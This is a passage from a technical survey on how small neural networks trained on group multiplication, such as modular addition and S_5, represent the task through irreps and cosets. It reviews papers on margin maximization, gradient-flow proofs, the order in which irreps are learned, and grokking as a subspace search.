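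The same picture can be used to bound the error without trying every input. Within each rectangle, the curve can differ from its sampled value by at most its steepest slope times the distance from the sampling point. The slope is never more than 2 for any x, y and z, so one pass through the neurons covers all inputs. The provable bounds were much looser than the true error because they use the steepest slope everywhere.

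Using one angle for both inputs leaves the factor |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| in the logits, so the correct answer's lead depends on the difference between the inputs, and the network is not bi-equivariant. The factor is close to 0 when the two embeddings point in nearly opposite directions. Modulo 59, its smallest value is about 0.027, so at the worst pairs a frequency contributes less than 3% of its full signal. A network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some give a strong signal where others are weak. Yip and colleagues found that their models also use a secondary frequency, twice as high as each main one. Its factor is |cos(ω(x − y))|, which is close to 1 where the main frequency's factor is close to 0.

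The cyclic networks in the 2023 tables may also have lost these secondary frequencies, since the restricted loss discards any frequency too weak in the logits to count as one of the network's irreps. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on those networks.

With separate weights for x and y, α and β can vary independently. The leftover factor becomes |cos((ω(x − y) + α − β)/2)|, so neurons with different values of α − β are weak at different values of x − y, and a spread of α − β values would largely even this out. Such a spread is a sparse sample of the full set of pairs. Wu and colleagues suspected something similar in the S_5 networks with missing pairs, and the cyclic groups show that a network can work this way. The calculation for S_5 is harder because its five vectors do not form a continuous circle, and nobody has yet written down the sum that those networks approximate.

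### Approximate cosets

A second proposal for modular addition keeps the language of cosets and loosens the definition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an approximate coset is a set of numbers that a neuron of a given frequency treats almost alike. Let the modulus be n, let the neuron have frequency f (so ω = 2πf/n), and let q be the greatest common divisor of f and n. The step size d is the number for which d · (f/q) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n/q. An approximate coset around c is then

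{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where k₁ and k₂ can be any numbers from 1 to n.

The paper compares the moduli 66 and 67, and frequency 11 is an example of the difference. Modulo 66, the neuron's function is cos(2π · 11x/66) = cos(2πx/6), which depends only on the remainder of x modulo 6. The multiples of 6 form a subgroup with 11 elements, and the function is constant on each of its six cosets. It is positive on the three cosets with remainders 0, 1 and 5.

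There is no such subgroup modulo 67. The step size is 61, because 11 × 61 = 671 leaves remainder 1, and 61 is equivalent to −6. Moving x by 6 changes the neuron's angle by 1/67 of a turn, so its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are close but no longer equal. The function is positive on the 33 numbers within 16 steps of 6 from 0 in either direction, which form an approximate coset.

The proposed algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 6 and 11 have no common factor, the theorem says that a number's remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 together determine it modulo 66. Each remainder places the answer in one coset, and only one number modulo 66 lies in both cosets. Membership in an approximate coset is a matter of degree, so each frequency gives a high score to the right answer and to the numbers a few steps away from it. Adding the scores from several frequencies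 singles out the right answer, as in the representation account.

The paper proves that simple neurons in the first hidden layer activate on approximate cosets. This is a weak test of the account because of how approximate cosets are defined. For a fixed y, a simple neuron fires when a cosine of x is above some threshold. The values of x that satisfy this always form an unbroken run in steps of d, so they are an approximate coset regardless of what the network computes. The definition even allows the run to cover the whole group. By comparison, the S_5 result could easily have failed, because a function chosen without regard to subgroups will not be constant on the cosets of any of them.

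It also matters that y is held fixed. Across all input pairs with a given sum, the factor that depends on x − y is positive about as often as it is negative, so the neuron fires on roughly half of these pairs, whatever the sum is. Whether it fires therefore gives almost no information about the sum. The information is in how strongly it fires, which the integral uses. In the exact S_5 circuit, by contrast, a neuron is always silent when the product is in its coset.

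What one can test is the assumption that the neurons are sinusoids of a single frequency with the right output angle. The team checked this in networks with one to four layers, both transformers and simpler networks, for prime and composite moduli, and reports that the simple neuron model held across them. A second testable prediction concerns the number of frequencies. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines, so that the right answer scores m. The paper proves that every wrong answer trails by more than δm with probability at least r if

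m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For r = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough when n = 113, and eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies found in trained networks grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use all of the available frequencies (56 for n = 113). The logarithmic growth fits the idea that a network adds evidence from several frequencies, but it does not depend on describing that evidence as cosets, because the proof uses only the cosines.

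The paper presents approximate cosets as common ground between modular addition and the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found in permutation groups. They support the coset account less than this suggests, because defining them requires an irrep. The step size d is computed from the frequency, and a frequency is an irrep. The exact cosets of S_5, by contrast, can be defined without any representation.

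Dihedral groups should show both exact and approximate cosets, since they have some useful subgroups but need many vectors. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reports that the pre-activations in simple multilayer networks concentrate on both kinds. The ρ-set formula gives a reason for this. A vector on a mirror line of the 59-sided polygon yields a function that is exactly constant on each of 59 two-element cosets. The function varies like a cosine across these cosets, so neighboring cosets get nearly the same value. A neuron can therefore be exactly constant on small cosets and almost constant on larger collections of them.

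### Two groups with the same character table

In an unreviewed experiment posted online in 2026, a researcher tried to separate the representation and coset accounts by training small transformers on a dihedral group and a dicyclic group, both with 104 elements. The two groups have the same character table but different subgroups, and 13 of the dicyclic group's two-dimensional irreps are quaternionic, while all of the dihedral group's are real. The researcher fitted a linear classifier to predict from the activations which coset of a subgroup contains the product. On average it did no better than a classifier given only the irreps that the network used, so the cosets carried no extra signal. However, the researcher tested only the seven proper normal subgroups of each group, which leaves out the dihedral group's 52 two-element subgroups generated by reflections. The S_5 circuits rely mainly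 on subgroups that are not normal, such as H_i and F_20. The ρ-set account would also predict no extra signal, since its neurons are constant on cosets and also stay within one irrep. The clearest difference between the groups was that the dicyclic networks took about twice as long to generalize. Another result changed between the two versions of the write-up. With 27 matched pairs of runs, the groups did not differ significantly in how much of the variance in the logits the full representation matrices explained beyond their traces. With 105 pairs they did (6.3% for the dihedral group and 3.8% for the dicyclic group), in the opposite direction to the one the researcher had expected.

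## Why training arrives at these weights

Researchers have also tried to prove that gradient descent leads to these weights. Such a proof could support one account over another, for example by showing that neurons must concentrate on cosets. The existing proofs explain why each neuron uses a single irrep and recover most of the ρ-set formula for a single neuron, but they do not show that neurons concentrate on cosets.

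### The network with the widest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which network of a given weight size answers every input correctly by the widest margin, where the margin is the correct answer's smallest lead on any input pair. This matters for training because, by an earlier theorem, when the loss includes a penalty on large weights, the networks with the lowest loss approach the widest possible margin as that penalty shrinks toward zero.

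Their network has the same three functions per neuron as the S_5 networks, but it squares the pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU. For modular addition, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a positive constant times

Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the neuron's two input functions and its output function, and j runs over the nonzero frequencies. Each term multiplies three coefficients, while the limit on weight size applies to their squares. A neuron that puts a share s_j of its squared size on frequency j can therefore contribute at most an amount proportional to Σ s_j^(3/2). This is largest when one share is 1. Dividing the weights evenly between two frequencies lowers the maximum to 71%.

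The theorem for general groups applies when a group's irreps are all real, the network has at least 2Σd³ hidden neurons, and Σ d^(3/2) χ(g) is negative for every g other than e. Both sums run over the nontrivial irreps, where d is the dimension of an irrep and χ its character. Under these conditions, each neuron in every maximum-margin network uses a single nontrivial irrep, and every nontrivial irrep has at least one neuron. S_5 narrowly meets the character condition, since the sum is about −0.3 for a 5-cycle. When Morwani and colleagues trained squared networks on S_5, the margin approached the predicted value and each neuron ended up using a single irrep.

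All three accounts accept that each neuron uses one irrep. The claim that every irrep appears is false for the ReLU networks in the dispute, which typically use only two. The theorem requires 1,190 hidden neurons for S_5, but those networks have 128. ReLU neurons are also less concentrated on one irrep than the theorem predicts, at least for addition modulo 71, where Morwani and colleagues found that the strongest frequency held about 90% of the power of a ReLU neuron's input weights, compared with almost exactly 100% for a squared neuron.

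### One neuron climbing an energy

A maximum-margin theorem describes the best network, but training may not reach it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes the training itself, again with squared pre-activations. The network trains on the full table of input pairs, with the size of each neuron's three functions fixed so that only their directions change. The setup also keeps the logits close to zero, where the loss is approximately a constant plus the average logit minus the correct logit. This approximate loss is a sum of one term per neuron, so the neurons train independently.

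As before, let A, B and C be the coefficient matrices of a neuron's left, right and output functions at an irrep ρ, so that w_l(x) includes the term tr(ρ(x)A). For real irreps, and up to a constant, training increases the quantity

Ω = Σ_ρ tr(CᵀBA) / d_ρ²,

which the team calls an energy. The sum runs over the nontrivial irreps. The theorem concerns gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. With probability one over the random starting weights, every coefficient matrix tends to zero except at one nontrivial irrep (and its complex conjugate, where the two differ). The three remaining matrices have rank one, and up to positive factors they satisfy

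C = BA, A = BᵀC, B = CAᵀ.

The proof classifies the points where the flow can come to rest and eliminates all but one kind:

- **Negative energy.** At each irrep, the flow multiplies the differences between the squared sizes of A, B and C by a common factor, which grows as long as the energy is negative. The sizes are bounded, so the neuron can settle at negative energy only if the differences were exactly zero at the start. Random weights have that property with probability zero. The same goes for neurons that end up with only a constant part.
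- **Several irreps, higher rank or zero energy.** These resting points are saddles, from which at least one direction leads uphill. The team proves that the starting points from which the flow ends at a saddle have total volume zero.

The remaining resting points have positive energy and rank one, and each uses a single irrep. The 3/2 power also explains the rank, because spreading a matrix's size over several singular values lowers the energy, just as spreading it over several irreps does.

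The theorem assumes no weight decay. It also assumes that the network trains on every pair, so it does not cover late generalization to unseen pairs. It describes the infinite-time limit under the approximate loss, but the paper proves only that the true flow stays near the approximate one for a fixed time when the logits start small enough. In an experiment on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, the neurons did settle into single irreps, and their coefficient matrices approached rank one.

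The three relations determine the form of a neuron. Write A = abᵀ and B = b′cᵀ. Then C is a multiple of b′bᵀ, and the relation A = BᵀC makes c a positive multiple of a. Up to scaling, the neuron is

w_l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, w_r(y) = aᵀρ(y)b′, w_u(z) = bᵀρ(z)b′.

This is the formula that Wu and colleagues fitted to trained ReLU networks, with b′ replaced by its negative. But the theorem does not show that b and b′ come from a finite set permuted by the group, that different neurons share the same a, or that every pair of vectors has a corresponding neuron. An argument in which neurons train independently could hardly establish the last two.

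### Which irreps come first

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied the order in which irreps appear. Their networks receive k group elements and output the product of all of them. Each element enters as a rearranged copy of one fixed list of numbers, v, and the network is trained to output the corresponding copy for the product, with the squared error as the loss. When the weights start out vanishingly small, neurons stay near zero for a long time while they turn toward whatever would most reduce the remaining error. Then a few of them grow suddenly and the loss drops. Each drop adds one irrep (with its conjugate), and the next to appear is the one with the largest value of

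‖v̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C_ρ d_ρ)^((k−1)/2).

Here ‖v̂(ρ)‖ is the largest factor by which the transform of v at ρ can stretch a vector, and C_ρ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for others. The input encoding therefore determines the order. With the one-hot encoding of the S_5 networks, every ‖v̂(ρ)‖ is 1, so the score depends only on the dimension. For a product of two elements, the scores are 1 for the sign, 0.50 for the 4-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the 5-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the 6-dimensional one.

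Marchetti and colleagues regard this as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues rejected. They suggest that the earlier team missed the order because the scores are so close when k = 2. The S_5 networks partly fit the prediction, since they learn the sign irrep first and never learn the 6-dimensional one. However, they are biased toward the standard irrep over the sign-standard irrep, although the formula scores the two equally.

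The Yale team reports the opposite bias. In wide squared networks trained on S_4, irreps of higher dimension attracted more neurons. Yet the highest energy a neuron can reach with one irrep is also proportional to 1/√(C_ρ d_ρ), so the two papers agree on which peaks are highest. The biases differ because neurons reach the peaks differently. In the Yale set-up, every neuron has a fixed size and climbs the peak that its starting weights favor, and random weights place more of their size in larger irreps. When the starting weights are vanishingly small, the neurons with the steepest improvement grow first and change the error that the others respond to. The bias therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the task.

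The squared-error loss also explains why these networks go on to learn every irrep in the encoding, since it requires them to reproduce a full list of numbers. A network trained to classify only has to rank the correct answer first, which one faithful irrep can do.

### A subspace computed before training

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the group's symmetry to predict where the embeddings of the S_5 networks should end up. Their networks and training data follow those of Stander and colleagues. Twenty runs without intervention memorized the training pairs within 390 steps, but the median run reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs only at step 64,050.

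Each coordinate of an embedding is a function on S_5. Multiplying x on the left by g and y on the right by h changes the answer from xy to g(xy)h. This relabels the elements without changing the task. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for subspaces that respect relabeling on both sides. They prove that a projection commutes with all left and right multiplications exactly when it projects onto the full d²-dimensional subspaces of some set of irreps. The projection for one irrep is

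P = (d/|G|) Σ_g χ(g) R(g),

where R(g) is the permutation matrix that moves the entry for x to gx, and χ is replaced by its complex conjugate if it is not real. The proof has three steps. A projection that commutes with right multiplication amounts to convolution with a single function. If it also commutes with left multiplication, that function is constant on conjugacy classes and hence a combination of characters. Because projecting twice is the same as projecting once, each irrep is either kept whole or removed.

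They then require that the set of irreps be faithful and as small as possible. For S_5 this leaves two candidates, the 16-dimensional subspaces of the standard and sign-standard irreps. The theorem concerns subspaces that respect the symmetry and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds one of them, so they tested this by experiment.

| Treatment of the S_5 embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| untouched | generalizes at step 64,050 (median) |
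| confined to the 16-dimensional subspace | generalizes at step 150 (median) |
| projected onto it once, before training | generalizes at steps 240 to 270 |
| starting weights rotated toward a random subspace of the same size | no speed-up |
| confined to a random subspace | never fits the training pairs |
| confined to a coset basis, or to half of one irrep's subspace | never generalizes |
| sign and trivial irreps only | 149 of 8,640 unseen pairs correct |
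| trivial irrep only | 75 of 8,640 unseen pairs correct |

A counting argument explains the last two results. Let K be the subgroup of elements that all the permitted irreps send to the identity matrix. Two inputs that differ by an element of K have the same embedding, so the network's output depends only on which cosets of K contain x and y. Those two cosets contain |K|² input pairs, whose products are spread evenly over the |K| elements of a third coset. The network gives the same answer for all these pairs, so it is right on at most |K| of them, and its accuracy over all input pairs cannot exceed 1/|K|. With only the sign and trivial irreps, K is A_5 and the limit is 1/60, or about 144 of the 8,640 unseen pairs. With the trivial irrep alone, the limit is 1/120, or about 72 pairs. The results in the table differ slightly from these limits because the unseen pairs are a random sample.

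These cosets come from a normal subgroup and appear because the network has lost information. They differ from the cosets of H_i on which trained neurons concentrate, so the experiment does not favor the coset account. It is also not evidence that the network multiplies matrices, because every account uses a faithful irrep.

Stronger evidence suggests that the delay is largely a search for the subspace. Untouched networks ended with a median of 90.5% of their embeddings' squared size in the 16-dimensional subspace, compared with 13.3% for random weights. When Jeong and colleagues rotated the embeddings toward the subspace at step 5,000 of an otherwise untouched run, the remaining delay fell by a factor of 2.2. For much of the delay, the network's group-structured output was almost entirely the sign irrep (96% at step 10,000), which cannot raise accuracy above 1/60. However, eight of the twenty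 runs generalized without completing the search, ending with between 33% and 58% of their embeddings' squared size in the subspace.

The team also claims that the embeddings must contain an irrep's whole subspace, because the solution that multiplies matrices uses every matrix entry. The ρ-set circuit is an exception, because its left embedding needs only the four entries of ρ(x)a. Runs with half a subspace and with a coset basis failed, so some partial subspaces do not work. A decisive test would confine the left embedding to the entries of ρ(x)a and the right embedding to those of aᵀρ(y), for one fixed a.

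Neither symmetry nor dimension predicts whether a network will learn the standard or the sign-standard irrep. Yet in all twenty runs without intervention, the networks learned the same one, regardless of which had the larger share of the starting weights. Jeong and colleagues identify it as the irrep of the known coset circuit, which is presumably the standard one. When they raised the other irrep's starting share from the chance level of 13.3% to 15%, networks learned that irrep instead in three of ten runs, and at 18% this happened in all ten.

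They do not know why the networks always learn the standard irrep rather than the sign-standard irrep. Margin cannot be the reason, since the sign-standard irrep has the wider margin. The reason could be that a complete standard circuit has fewer neurons. Training the same networks with a much wider hidden layer would test this.

### From squares to ReLU

The networks in the original dispute use ReLU, and the single-irrep theorem does not carry over to ReLU unchanged. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, constructs a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table of addition modulo a prime p ≥ 5, without weight decay. At the start, only the input pair (0, 0) activates the neuron, and its output weights count against the correct answer. Training therefore lowers its activation until no input activates it, after which its weights never change.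 Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies then holds a share of 2/(p − 1) of the non-constant part of the weights. Nearby starting weights behave the same way, so the outcome has positive probability. In a variant from an appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, the neuron stays active forever and memorizes one entry of the table.

A silent neuron contributes nothing to a network's output, and weight decay would shrink its weights to zero. The counterexample is therefore compatible with the single-irrep neurons in trained networks, but any theorem for ReLU has to exclude such cases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a milder departure, in which ReLU neurons that each started at a single frequency developed small values at other frequencies during training.

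### Where the cosets come from

A rank-one neuron bᵀρ(x)a concentrates on cosets only if a or b has a nontrivial stabilizer. In a faithful irrep, the vectors fixed by some non-identity element lie in finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces, so a randomly chosen vector is almost never one of them. Cosets therefore appear only if training moves a or b toward these subspaces.

With squared pre-activations, training does not favor weights that make a neuron constant on cosets. None of these papers makes this argument, but it follows from the energy formula. If a, b and b′ have length 1, then tr(CᵀBA) is 1 whatever their directions. For a real irrep, rotating each of the three vectors separately also changes neither the energy nor the probability of any starting weights. The directions at the end of training are therefore uniformly random, and with probability one a neuron in a faithful real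 irrep is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup.

The random directions make the representation account literally true for a very wide squared network. Squaring the pre-activation produces the term 2 · bᵀρ(x)a · aᵀρ(y)b′, which contains the matrix ρ(x)aaᵀρ(y). The average of aaᵀ over random a is the identity divided by d, so the neurons together compute ρ(x)ρ(y). The terms that depend on x alone or y alone average to zero, and each irrep's share of the logit is proportional to χ(xyz⁻¹). The theory of squared networks thus supports the representation account, even though that account's middle step is the one that fits trained ReLU networks least well.

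For a ReLU neuron the energy does depend on the directions. The same approximation of the loss gives

½ · average over all x, y of |w_l(x) + w_r(y)| · w_u(xy),

because the linear half of the ReLU averages to zero. Take the neuron from the five-vector circuit with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and scale all its vectors to length 1. When xy is in the shared coset, the pre-activation is zero and the output weight is −1. Otherwise the output weight is ¼. The energy works out to about 0.071, while the average over random directions of b and b′ is about 0.041.

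This neuron is also a local maximum of the energy among all neurons with the same weight sizes, including those that mix irreps. If a small disturbance makes its input weights vary within a coset, some inputs with xy in the shared coset get a nonzero pre-activation. The absolute value rises in proportion to the disturbance, which lowers the energy because the output weight is negative. On the other inputs, the first-order effects cancel if the left weight for each object k is proportional to the number of entries of a below a_k minus the number above it. For five different entries these differences are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so the evenly spaced a is the one that meets this condition. The kink in the ReLU at zero therefore keeps the neuron's input weights constant within each coset.

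This calculation suggests that the ReLU alone can make coset neurons stable, without weight decay or a limit on width. It is consistent with Stander and colleagues' finding that most of the neurons they examined were constant on cosets almost to numerical precision, and with Wu and colleagues' networks that lack some pairs of vectors but whose individual neurons still concentrate on cosets. The calculation may also be relevant to the tie between irreps, because multiplying the neuron's three functions by the sign turns it into a sign-standard neuron and lowers its energy by a quarter. With squares in place of the ReLU, the energy would stay the same.

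However, the calculation does not show that training from ordinary starting weights reaches this maximum. It assumes the full table and logits near zero, while the one neuron whose concentration Stander and colleagues tracked through training became constant on cosets only after step 100,000. It also cannot explain why neurons share the same a. All 120 orderings of the five entries give equally high maxima, so neurons that trained independently would end up with different orderings. Wu and colleagues found higher loss and larger weights in networks where a varies, so weight decay may favor a common a later in training, but nobody has tested this.

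The origin of the coset structure is therefore still unknown. Morwani and colleagues trained squared networks on S_5 but reported only which irreps their neurons used. Measuring the coset concentration of such networks would show whether the ReLU is necessary. Training ReLU networks without weight decay, or with thousands of hidden neurons, would test the other two candidate explanations.
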